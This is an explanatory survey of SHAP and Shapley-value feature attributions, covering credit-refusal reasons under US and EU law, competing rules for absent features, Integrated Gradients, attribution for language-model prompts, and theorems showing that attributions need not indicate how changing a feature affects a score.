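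The study lists nine limitations. First, SHAP values reflect associations that help prediction, not causes, so only pilot programmes with a proper causal design could confirm that an intervention fits. SHAP also has no unique way to divide credit among correlated features such as income, poverty and education. The model has no data on whether a provider serves an area, so "rural" stands in for terrain, cost and competition, which call for different remedies. Han has also not checked whether errors differ by the racial make-up of an area, and says this must be done before anyone uses the model.

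Some of Han's own checks support this caution. The feature with the largest average SHAP value was one Han had constructed by multiplying income by education. When Han removed all 14 constructed combinations and retrained the model, its accuracy was unchanged, but income by itself then ranked first. A different grouping method also assigned many tracts to different groups.

If officials could investigate only a tenth of all tracts, choosing them by the model's predictions would capture 38.0% of the national shortfall, compared with 35.2% if they chose the poorest tracts. This gain comes from the predictions and doesn't require SHAP. Officials can use SHAP for ideas about what to investigate once they arrive, which is the only use Han claims for it.

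### Reasons for refusing credit

Credit is a promising case for SHAP because American law already requires something like an attribution. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a rejected applicant is entitled to the principal reasons. According to *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026), the lender must either state specific reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them, and the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered or scored. Sudjianto and Burakov consulted the regulation and its official interpretations in September 2026.

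A ranked list of SHAP contributions works well when a lender has to explain a past decision, because the lender does not have to forecast anything. If the lender fills in absent features from a reference applicant's record, a feature that the model ignores always gets a contribution of 0, so it cannot appear as a reason for the decision.

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, worked out such a method at the bank Wells Fargo. They take the declined applicant D and a reference applicant A whom the model would accept, and divide the gap f(D) − f(A) among the features. For two features with an interaction,

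f = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂,

the share of the first feature is

E₁ = b₁(D₁ − A₁) + b₁₂(D₁ − A₁)(D₂ + A₂)/2.

The interaction term uses the average of the two applicants' values for the other feature, and swapping the two features gives E₂. In the model 10a + 20ab, suppose D has neither a job nor a guarantor and A has both. Then the job's share is −10 − 10 = −20 and the guarantor's is −10, and they add up to the full gap of −30. If the notice gives one principal reason, it will be the missing job.

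Nair and colleagues accept any reference point in the region of approved applicants and describe several. Lenders commonly choose one near the best possible value of every feature, though the median might be more reasonable. The best choice for the applicant is the nearest point at which the model would approve her, because reaching it requires the smallest change. The search could also cover only features that she finds easier to change. But the nearest point differs between applicants, which a lender may find hard to explain to its customers.

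Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much this choice matters. They simulated credit records with a known rule for the risk of default, trained a tree model on them, and declined the riskiest 20% of applicants. They explained the decisions in terms of six blocks of related features, such as late payments or the use of credit cards and other revolving credit. Replacing whole blocks avoids comparisons with impossible records. Utilisation, for example, is the balance divided by the credit limit, so replacing only one of the three would make them inconsistent.

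For each declined applicant, they picked 50 reference applicants who had only just passed. They replaced the blocks in each reference's record with the declined applicant's, one at a time, and recorded how the score changed. They then averaged each block's changes over every order of replacement. Six blocks have only 64 combinations, so the Shapley values could be calculated exactly. The final attribution is the average over the 50 references.

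They chose the references either at random from everyone who had only just passed or by taking those most similar to the applicant in the features the model uses. Switching between the two methods changed the leading block for 32% of declined applicants. Errors in the trained model mattered much less. With the references held fixed, the trained model and the true rule agreed on the leading block for 93% of applicants.

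One applicant had an account at least 90 days past due and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000. Her attributions below are in log odds, where an increase of 0.69 doubles the odds of default, so positive numbers count against her.

| Block | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Age of credit file | +0.40 | 0.00 |
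| Recent applications for credit | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Instalment debt | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Compared with the random references, her late payments account for more than the whole gap, and her use of credit makes almost no difference because the references also used 53% of their limits on average. Compared with the similar references, her borrowing is the main reason for the gap, because they had all paid late at some point but used only 27% of their limits. Sudjianto and Burakov picked her because the change was unusually large, but her record, her score and the model are the same in both columns.

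Both columns add up to her gap, apart from rounding, because the efficiency axiom makes the attributions add up whatever the reference group is. An exact total therefore shows that the lender divided the gap correctly, but is no evidence that it compared her with the right people. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, the methods for selecting reasons listed in the official interpretations of Regulation B include comparing an applicant with those at or slightly above the passing score, or with all applicants. The interpretations do not specifically address Shapley values for blocks of features.

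A lender could at least calculate the reasons both ways. For 68% of the simulated applicants, both calculations would give the same leading block, and the lender could state it with more confidence. For the rest, the lender would have to name the comparison for the notice to be honest, for instance by telling an applicant that she had borrowed more than accepted applicants with similar late payments.

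Even a stable reason may be poor advice. She cannot tell from "revolving credit" whether her balance was too high or her limit too low. Her oldest account was over 24 years old, yet with the random references, the age of her file counts against her. Sudjianto and Burakov had built a rule in which a newer file lowers the risk of people who use much of their credit, and they warn against concluding that a long history is generally bad. The +0.40 for the age of her file correctly accounts for her score but makes no sense as a suggestion.

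### A different question in European law

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result.

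That suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation, which SHAP values do not provide. In the small credit model, suppose again that the bank approves scores of 20 or more. For the applicant with neither a job nor a guarantor, the missing job is the main reason for refusal, accounting for −20 of the −30 points. If she found a job, she would score 10, and the bank would refuse her again. Only a job and a guarantor together would have changed the result. The list of reasons would be a fair answer to the American question, but it would not give her the counterfactual explanation the Court had in mind.

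Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is closer to the American approach in requiring that explanations for certain high-risk systems cover the main elements of the decision. A lender might offer a ranked attribution as part of such an explanation. But the explanation must also cover the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure. SHAP values describe only the score, so they cannot show whether a loan officer reviewed it, overruled it or passed it on.

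## Which Shapley value SHAP computes

A Shapley calculation has to fill in values for the features it treats as absent. Sudjianto and Burakov do this by choosing reference applicants. Other methods can give very different attributions, and one of them gives credit to features that the model never uses. So "the SHAP value of income" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the method.

### Three rules for absent features

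Write x_S for the explained input's values on the known features S, and R for the remaining features. Capital X stands for a case drawn at random from the data, and E for the average over such cases. The three main value functions are:

- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Average the model's output over the cases that share the known values.
- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]. Keep the known values and take the others from cases in the whole data set, whether or not those cases resemble the explained input.
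- Single-baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R). Keep the known values and take the others from one baseline x′.

Shapley's theorem requires the empty group to have value 0, so the analyst subtracts v(∅) from every group's value. This does not change how much a feature adds to any group. A feature's marginal attribution is the average of its single-baseline attributions over all the baselines in the data.

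Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare the first two rules on the model f = x₁, which ignores its second feature. In the data, the two features are always equal: both are 0 in half of the cases and 1 in the other half. The table gives the Shapley values for the input (1,1) under these two rules and under the single-baseline rule with a baseline of (0,0).

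| Rule | v(∅) | v(x₁) | v(x₂) | v(both) | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Single-baseline | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The conditional rule gives x₂ half the credit because anyone who learns that x₂ is 1 can infer that x₁ is 1 too. Each of the three rows gives the correct Shapley values for a different game.

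Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the conditional and marginal rules agree if the features are independent. They also point out that the marginal rule is ambiguous, because an analyst can draw the absent features together from one real case, which preserves the links among them, or draw each one separately. For the model x₁x₂ with the same data, drawing the features together gives an average output of 1/2, and drawing them separately gives 1/4. For the input (1,1), each feature then has a Shapley value of 0.25 by the first method and 0.375 by the second.

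SHAP software has not always followed SHAP's own definition. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional rule, but their general algorithm, Kernel SHAP, estimates them as if the features were independent. Kumar and colleagues compared the rule behind each algorithm with the one it really approximates:

| Algorithm | Rule in its definition | Rule it approximates |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | conditional | marginal |
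| Tree SHAP, original version | conditional | conditional |
| Tree SHAP, "interventional" version | marginal | marginal |

The original Tree SHAP, which weights each branch by its share of training cases, is a special case. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that this method implicitly assumes "the distribution generated by the tree". Since a tree contains no information about features it does not use, this version always gives those features a value of zero, although the conditional rule can give them a nonzero value. Two analysts who report SHAP values for the same model may therefore have computed different quantities.

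### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

Sundararajan and Najmi's main criticism is of the conditional rule, calculated directly from the training data. To find v(S), this method keeps only the training cases that match the explained input on S and averages the model's output over them. They show what can go wrong with the model f = y² and these cases, where ε is a tiny share:

| Share of cases | x | y | y² |
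|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The average output is almost exactly 2.5, so the attributions for the input (5,5) must sum to 22.5. Every case with x = 5 has an output of 25, so learning x first raises v from 2.5 to 25, and learning y then adds nothing. If y comes first, it adds all 22.5 and x adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 11.25, although x is a dummy feature that never changes the output. The marginal rule gives 0 to x and 22.5 to y.

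This is consistent with Shapley's dummy axiom, which applies to the game v. The feature x does not affect f, but it does affect v, because v also depends on which values occur together. Sundararajan and Najmi accept that the earlier uniqueness theorems are true of v, but they object that readers want the axioms to hold for the model.

They also argue that the conditional rule violates linearity, but their example shows only that conditional attributions depend on which features the analyst lists. With y as the only feature, the model y² gives y 22.5 points. The model f = x gives y nothing, yet the sum y² + x gives y only 13.25. The set of players changes between these models. If x and y are both players throughout, y gets 11.25 from y² and 2 from x, which add up to 13.25.

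Another of their examples is more serious for an applicant. In lending terms, it describes a bank that gives 100 points for a steady job and 1 point for a guarantor. The bank's data contain three equally common kinds of applicant: those with both, those with only a job and those with only a guarantor. The conditional rule gives an applicant with both about −7.9 for her guarantor, and an applicant with only a job about +16.1 for having none. This is because everybody without a guarantor in these data has a job, so lacking a guarantor raises the expected score. If the applicant with both dropped her guarantor because of the negative value, she would lose a point.

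### Too few matching cases

Most data sets contain features such as income or blood pressure that can take many values. If an applicant shares no feature value with anyone else in the data, any one of her values is enough to identify her. The first feature to enter then moves v from the average score to hers, and the others add nothing. Averaging over the orders gives every feature the same share, whatever the model does with it.

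Sundararajan and Najmi tested this on records of 442 diabetes patients. They trained a linear model to predict disease progression over a year from ten features: age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood measurements. They used Lasso, a training method that sets many coefficients to zero. The resulting model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, and explained 35% of the variance. The conditional rule still gave non-zero attributions to the seven unused features, while the single-baseline rule gave them zero. After tiny random noise was added to make every value unique, the conditional rule gave all ten features identical attributions, including sex, which the model does not use, and body mass index, which has the largest coefficient.

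A natural fix is to count two values as matching if they are close. Sundararajan and Najmi tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, got different attributions, and found no clear basis for choosing between the two tolerances.

The equal shares result from how the conditional averages are estimated, so a better estimate might avoid them. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, by Aas and colleagues, models the links among the features instead of looking for exact matches, for example with a multivariate normal distribution. Frye and colleagues train a neural network to predict the model's output from inputs with some features hidden. Yeh, Lee and colleagues prove in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) that the network with the lowest possible training error returns exactly the averages over matching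 cases. A sufficiently flexible network would therefore produce the equal shares again, though strong limits on its flexibility may prevent this. Even a perfect estimate would give x its 11.25 points in the example with y², because that result comes from the rule itself.

One of Sundararajan and Najmi's criticisms also applies to the marginal rule. Let the model be x + y with independent features, where x is 2 with probability p and otherwise 1, and y is 2 with probability q and otherwise 1. For the input (2,2), x gets 1 − p and y gets 1 − q. The model treats the two features alike and they have the same value, but their attributions differ unless p = q. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues disagree, reasoning that the value further from its average does more to explain why the output is above average. Their argument is better if the question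 is why this output differs from the average, but the unequal attributions could mislead someone who wants to know how the formula treats the two features.

### The uniqueness of Baseline Shapley

Sundararajan and Najmi recommend the single-baseline rule, which they call Baseline Shapley, and support it with a uniqueness theorem about the model f itself. They assume that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). Apart from some technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is then the only method that satisfies linearity, the dummy axiom, symmetry and two further requirements:

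- Affine scale invariance: a feature's units and zero point do not matter, so a temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius and Fahrenheit.
- Demand monotonicity: if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature cannot lower its attribution.

The conditional rule violated the second requirement in the example with the guarantor. Sundararajan and Najmi prove the theorem by turning the explanation into a cost-sharing problem that economists had already solved, in which several people split the cost of a service according to how much each demands. They first shift and flip the features so that the baseline is zero and no value of the explained input is negative, which leaves the attributions unchanged because of scale invariance. Next they write the model as the difference between two functions that never decrease, and linearity lets them handle each separately. A 1999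 theorem by Friedman and Moulin then leaves only one way to divide each cost.

The theorem is stronger than Lundberg and Lee's because it does not take v as given. It still takes the baseline as given, however, and changing the baseline changes the attributions, as the earlier table of reference applicants showed. The theorem also does not cover methods that use the distribution of the data, since its axioms involve only the model, the input and the baseline. Someone who thinks an explanation should reflect how features occur together has no reason to accept that restriction.

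A small change to the list of axioms singles out a different method, Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017. Baseline Shapley switches features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time. Integrated Gradients moves all of them together along a straight line from x′ to x and records how sensitive the output is to each feature on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

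Here α is the fraction of the path completed, and the derivative is the rate at which the output changes with feature i at that point. If we split every feature into many small steps and treat each step as a separate player, the Shapley calculation approaches Integrated Gradients as the steps shrink, provided the model is smooth.

Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients can give different attributions for the same function. Let f = (x₁ + x₂)³, with a baseline of (0,0) and an explained input of (5,1), so the attributions sum to 6³ = 216. Baseline Shapley averages what each feature adds over the two orders in which the features can enter. x₁ adds 125 if it enters first and 216 − 1 = 215 if it enters second, so it gets 170. x₂ adds 1 or 91, so it gets 46. Integrated Gradients moves both features together along a straight line from the baseline to the input. At fraction α of the way, the features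 are 5α and α, and the partial derivative with respect to each is 3(6α)² = 108α². This averages 36 over the path, so x₁ gets 5 × 36 = 180 and x₂ gets 36.

Since the model depends only on the total of the two features, a split of 5 to 1 looks natural, and Sundararajan and Najmi find it "a bit more principled". Under their proportionality axiom, if f depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions must be proportional to the features' values. If this axiom replaces demand monotonicity, Integrated Gradients becomes the only method that satisfies the list. Each method is therefore the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms, and a user still needs a reason to prefer one list.

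The type of model may determine whether to use Integrated Gradients or Baseline Shapley. Integrated Gradients moves from a black image to a photograph through dimmer versions of the photograph, while Baseline Shapley combines black and real pixels into patchworks that no camera would produce. But Integrated Gradients needs a model whose output changes smoothly, so it cannot explain ensembles of decision trees. Its path also makes little sense for a yes-or-no feature such as having a guarantor, because values between yes and no have no meaning.

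### A baseline that suits the applicant

Sundararajan and Najmi discuss action in a single remark. They write that when a bank refuses an applicant, it is probably more useful to attribute the decision only to features she can change, such as whether she has a high school diploma, than to her age. The bank can do this by using a baseline that matches the applicant on every feature she cannot change. Switching such a feature from its baseline value to her value changes nothing, so its attribution is zero.

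Suppose a model gives 10 points for a diploma and 1 point for every five years of age, and the applicant is 25 and has no diploma. She scores 14 points less than a 45-year-old with a diploma, 10 because she has no diploma and 4 because she is younger. She scores 10 points less than a 25-year-old with a diploma, all of them because of the diploma.

They conclude that a suitable baseline can make the attributions relevant to the reader's decisions or actions. They do not claim that the resulting attributions predict the effect of a change, or that SHAP can never be actionable. They acknowledge that somebody has to select the baseline and that the reader has to understand how the explanation depends on it. They offer the marginal rule as an alternative when no single baseline is compelling.

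Matching the baseline on unchangeable features also removes information. An applicant who suspects that the bank penalised her for her age would see an attribution of zero for age, however heavily the model weighs it. This baseline would help her plan, but it would hide her grounds for contesting the decision.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal rule with an argument about causes. They distinguish between a person's real features and the numbers that somebody enters into the program. Suppose that people with steady jobs usually have high incomes. If we observe that an applicant has a job, we can also expect her income to be high. But if a programmer changes the entry for "job" in her file from 0 to 1, the entry for income stays as it was. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, "do" marks a value that somebody sets instead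 of observing, and the marginal rule computes

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)],

where Y is the program's output. This requires no theory of how jobs and incomes affect each other, because the entries are the only causes of the output. (Causal versions of SHAP, such as *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), do need one, because they ask how setting one real feature would affect the others.) On this view, Kernel SHAP's approximation was right and the definition it approximated was wrong. Janzing and colleagues therefore object to efforts like Aas's to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately. They limit their claim to the program, and their Y is a score, not an applicant's later conduct.

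Supporters of the conditional rule reply that the marginal rule runs the model on cases that could not exist. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a constructed feature, x₃ = x₁x₂. When x₁ and x₂ are known and x₃ is absent, the marginal rule takes x₃ from other cases, so the product is almost always wrong. The constructed features in Han's broadband model, such as income multiplied by education, would create the same problem. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its outputs there may be arbitrary, but they still enter the explanation. Yeh and colleagues attribute a similar concern to Frye and colleagues, and illustrate it with an image classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels as a dog. A developer can exploit this by altering a model only on unrealistic inputs, and Yeh and colleagues show that conditional attributions are also vulnerable to such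 manipulation.

The other argument for the conditional rule concerns proxies, features that stand in for something the model does not use directly. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index. The marginal rule gave body mass index no credit, but the conditional rule gave it some because it is correlated with features in the model. This reduced the other features' shares. They suggest that an auditor could use this property to notice that a model depends on a sensitive feature its developers had removed.

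Sundararajan and Najmi draw the opposite conclusion from the same property. If a model ignores a feature that fairness requires it to ignore, a conditional attribution could still persuade an auditor that the model is sensitive to it. Both views have merit, because a non-zero conditional value does not distinguish a model that uses the feature from one that uses something correlated with it. An auditor can test whether the model uses the feature by changing only that feature and checking whether the output changes. Chen and colleagues admit that there are other tools, such as a plain correlation analysis, for finding out whether the model uses something correlated with it.

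Their own position is that the choice depends on the purpose, which they describe as being "true to the model" or "true to the data". Their linear example from earlier, x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ with averages of 0 and the explained input (1,1,1), shows the difference. If all the variances are 1, x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ, the features are jointly normal and x₁ is independent of both, the two rules give:

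| Feature | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 2 | 2 + ρ/2 |
| x₃ | 3 | 3 − ρ/2 |

As ρ approaches 1, the conditional values of x₂ and x₃ both approach 2.5, because each feature tells us nearly everything about the other.

Chen and colleagues compared the rules on two tasks. For the first, they trained a model on LendingClub loans to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to their averages in that order, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further with the marginal ranking. As their own explanation suggests, this result follows largely from arithmetic. The log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so each marginal value equals the fall from setting that feature to its average. The test confirms that the marginal rule describes such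 a model correctly, but it didn't measure whether applicants who changed these features were more likely to repay their loans.

The second task was to discover which genes matter. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a Lasso model and ranked the genes by their average attributions. Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, so the model may leave out a gene that affects the response. The conditional rule gives such a gene some credit, and its ranking found more of the 40 genes. But they also found that Elastic Net, another training method, spreads the weight over correlated genes within the model, which can help the marginal rule. Part of the conditional rule's advantage therefore came from correcting for the choice of Lasso.

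The marginal and single-baseline rules are safer for an applicant who asks why a bank refused her, because a feature that the model ignores cannot have affected its decision. Chen and colleagues also recommend being true to the model for most uses of explainable AI. The conditional rule suits a researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about an outcome, though those measurements need not cause it.

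*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the marginal and conditional rules "a source of controversy". It lists Aas and Frye under the marginal rule and Sundararajan and Najmi under the conditional one, while Chen and colleagues list them the other way round.

Yeh and colleagues tried to combine the two aims with a fourth value function:

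v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R) × p(x_S, x′_R)

Here p is the probability density of the mixed input in the data, so unrealistic mixtures count for little. They prove that this is the only value function that satisfies their own list of axioms. However, the attributions then add up to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′) instead of the difference in score, so a feature can get credit for making an applicant more typical. In a test on images, they removed the pixels with the highest attributions first and measured how quickly f and f × p fell. Baseline Shapley did better on f, and their own method did better on f × p. The applicant's question is about the score f, which is the quantity Baseline Shapley divides among the features.

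### The same fact recorded twice

Kumar and colleagues think neither rule solves the problem. They show that Shapley values under the conditional rule can change when a feature is duplicated in the data. Suppose a model uses features A and B, and we add a third column, C, that always equals B. Knowing either B or C reveals the other, so v(B) = v(C) = v(BC) and v(AB) = v(AC) = v(ABC).

With three players, A enters first in a third of the orders. In the rest, it enters after B, C or both, and adds v(AB) − v(B) in each case. B adds something only if it enters before C, and it does so either in first place (a third of the orders) or directly after A (a sixth). Therefore

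φ(A) = (1/3)[v(A) − v(∅)] + (2/3)[v(AB) − v(B)]

φ(B) = φ(C) = (1/3)[v(B) − v(∅)] + (1/6)[v(AB) − v(A)].

Without the extra column, all the weights are 1/2:

φ′(A) = (1/2)[v(A) − v(∅)] + (1/2)[v(AB) − v(B)]

φ′(B) = (1/2)[v(B) − v(∅)] + (1/2)[v(AB) − v(A)].

In the earlier credit model, f = 10a + 20ab, a is having a job and b is having a guarantor. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, an applicant with both has v(∅) = 10, v(a) = 20, v(b) = 15 and v(ab) = 30. With two columns, the Shapley values are 12.5 for the job and 7.5 for the guarantor. If the bank also records the guarantor's signature in a separate column, the job gets 13.3 and the two guarantor columns get 3.3 each. The guarantor's total falls from 7.5 to 6.7, although no applicant's score has changed.

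Copying a column can also change the order of the reasons. Suppose a missing guarantor lowers an applicant's score by 12 points and a missing job lowers it by 10, with no interaction between them. The missing guarantor is then the main reason for her refusal. If the bank records the guarantor in two identical columns, each is assigned 6 of the 12 points, and the missing job becomes the main reason. A bank that had to state a single principal reason could therefore influence which reason it gave. Grouping related columns into blocks, as Sudjianto and Burakov do, prevents this, but someone has to decide which columns belong together.

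The marginal rule has a related problem. If b and c are always equal, the models 12b, 6b + 6c and 20b − 8c all give any real applicant the same score. But the marginal rule gives the two columns equal shares for the second model and shares of opposite sign for the third. The shares differ because the rule is faithful to each model's formula. An accident of training may have determined which formula the bank uses, so an applicant could learn more about that accident than about how the bank treats guarantors.

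### Why symmetry is necessary

Regardless of how absent features are handled, Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem also needs symmetry as an assumption. They left it out of their three properties because they thought it followed from consistency. Sundararajan and Najmi gave a counterexample in an appendix. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, fully proves that symmetry is not redundant.

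A method can have all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties and still give interchangeable features different credit. One such method removes features in a fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop in output. If two features are worth 1 each on their own and 3 together, removing the first lowers the output from 3 to 1, so it gets 2, and removing the second lowers it from 1 to 0, so it gets 1. The Shapley value gives each of them 1.5. The fixed-order method has the three properties because its credits add up to the total, absent features get 0, and a feature's credit never falls when that feature comes to add more.

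van Batenburg traces the mistake to a step where Lundberg and Lee swap two features, which is allowed only if symmetry already holds. He proves a corrected theorem with symmetry as a fourth property. It has to apply only to features that are present in the explained input. Otherwise, an absent feature, which must get 0, could force a present one with the same effect to get 0 as well, and the attributions would no longer add up.

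The correction doesn't change any SHAP value, but it shows how much the result depends on treating all orders of entry equally. In the model 10a + 20ab with a baseline of (0,0), a bank could credit the guarantor with 20 points or with none by fixing which feature enters first. Both attributions have the three original properties, and only symmetry rules them out.

### Leaving out part of a prompt

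A language model accepts text of any length, so an analyst can delete a piece of the prompt instead of inventing a replacement. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) asked GPT-4.1 mini which disease a patient most likely had, given a list of symptoms. Each symptom was a feature, which they made absent by leaving it out of the list. They used an empty prompt as the baseline.

Deletion is still a choice of value function, and it can change what the input means. If "cough" is deleted from a list of symptoms, the model may treat the patient as having no cough, when the analyst meant to mark the symptom as unknown. The conditional rule would instead average the model's output over patients with and without a cough who share the remaining symptoms.

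The analyst must also turn each answer into a number. Naudot and colleagues converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and measured how similar it was to the model's answer to the full prompt. The attributions therefore divide up this similarity rather than the probability of a disease. A symptom could receive credit because removing it changed the answer's wording, even if the diagnosis stayed the same.

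Language models usually generate text partly at random, so, unlike a credit model, they can give different answers to the same input. Shapley values add up as efficiency requires because, in each order, v(S) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign for every intermediate group S, and the two terms cancel. If the analyst sends the same prompt twice and gets two different answers, the terms do not cancel, and efficiency is no longer guaranteed. Averaging several answers reduces the discrepancy without removing it.

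Naudot and colleagues restore efficiency by storing the first answer to each prompt and reusing it. This also reduces the number of calls for ten symptoms from 10,240 to 1,024, but they warn that users may think the model is less random than it is. Another method needs even fewer calls because it considers only a few neighbouring symptoms at a time and keeps all the others in the prompt. With groups of three, it needs at most 64 calls for ten symptoms, but it violates both efficiency and symmetry, and the result can depend on a symptom's position in the list.

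## Whether a SHAP value tells what a change would do

Suppose a bank has chosen a value function, told its customers which one, and computed every SHAP value exactly. A refused applicant has one number for each feature and wants to know how changing a feature would affect her score. She can't reliably tell this from the SHAP values, even if the model is very simple. A positive value need not mean that increasing the feature would raise her score, a large value need not mean that changing it would make a big difference, and a zero need not mean that changing it would make none.

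### A positive value where every change does harm

Kumar and colleagues give an example with a single feature x, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1:

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

The average of (x − 1)² is the variance plus the squared distance from the mean to 1, which is 1 + 1 = 2, so the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2, which is the highest score this model can give, and any change to x would lower her score. Her only feature gets the whole difference from the average, +2. Since she also knows that her x is above average, she might well conclude, wrongly, that raising it further would help.

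SHAP values would mislead other people too. At x = 0 and at x = 2, the score is 1 and the SHAP value is +1, but the person at 0 should raise x and the person at 2 should lower it. At about x = 2.41, the score and the SHAP value are both 0, but lowering x to 2 would raise the score by 1. With only one feature, efficiency requires the SHAP value to equal the score minus the average, so it contains no information about the slope.

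With several features, SHAP values can also fail to show which feature's change would affect the output more. Suppose a model multiplies d independent features, each with mean 0. The average output is 0 until every feature is included, so a feature contributes only when it is added last. Every feature therefore gets an equal share, f(x)/d. With two features at (10, 0.1), the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5, but adding 1 to the first raises the output by 0.1, while adding 1 to the second raises it by 10. At (−10, −0.1) each feature again gets 0.5, but adding 1 to either one lowers the output.

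Comparing the applicant with someone the bank approved does not solve the problem, because the Shapley value still averages several contrasts, as it did for the guarantor in the model 10a + 20ab. You and Bian also warn, in *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), that the features with high attributions may not be the ones to change to reach a desired outcome.

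A different way of averaging would not fix this either, because one number per feature is sometimes too few. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two yes/no features are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Starting from (0,0), switching on either feature alone adds 0, and switching on both adds 1. No two numbers can match all three effects, since each would have to be 0 and they would also have to sum to 1. The errors must total at least 1, and SHAP's values of 1/2 each reach that minimum. In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2025) prove lower bounds of this kind for larger functions in which features act together. The bounds they calculate grow exponentially with the number of features, partly because the errors are summed over all subsets. The error disappears if suitable groups of features can have their own numbers.

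### Two models with the same attribution

These examples might be rare exceptions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that in any sufficiently rich class of models, similar failures exist for every input and every kind of local behaviour. Their theorem covers all attribution methods with two properties:

- Complete: the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline cases.
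- Linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets what it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Completeness is another name for Shapley's efficiency property. SHAP is both complete and linear under the marginal and single-baseline rules, and so is Integrated Gradients. The conditional rule can violate linearity when features depend on one another, because it sometimes credits a feature that the model ignores. This doesn't generally exempt it from results about complete and linear methods, since it gives the same values as the marginal rule when the features are independent.

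If a model uses only one feature, the other features get zero attribution by linearity, so by completeness this one gets the output minus the average output. That average depends on the model's outputs for people very different from the applicant. A designer can therefore choose any behaviour near the applicant and still give the attribution any value by adjusting the model elsewhere.

Suppose three credit models use only the size of the requested loan. Half of past applicants asked for $40,000 and half for $60,000. Each model's score changes linearly between the loan amounts in the table.

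| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at $40,000 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Score at $45,000 | 55 | 45 | 45 |
| Score at $60,000 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Average over past applicants | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| SHAP value at $40,000 | +10 | +10 | −10 |

An applicant who asked for $40,000 gets the same score and the same SHAP value from models A and B. Asking for $5,000 more would raise her score under A and lower it under B. Models B and C score her and similar applicants identically, but her SHAP values under the two models have opposite signs because the models score applicants who ask for $60,000 differently.

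Bilodeau and colleagues describe the reader's problem as a statistical test. The reader starts from the hypothesis that the score rises with the feature near this applicant, looks at the attribution, and either keeps the hypothesis or rejects it in favour of a falling score. She may toss a coin in doubtful cases. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models with a rising score, that she correctly keeps the hypothesis. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models with a falling score, that she correctly rejects it. The theorem states that

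specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Suppose the reader rejects the hypothesis with probability q whenever she sees +10. She is right about model A with probability 1 − q and about model B with probability q, and these add up to 1 for any q. Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a fair coin does just as well, because she is right about each model with probability 1/2.

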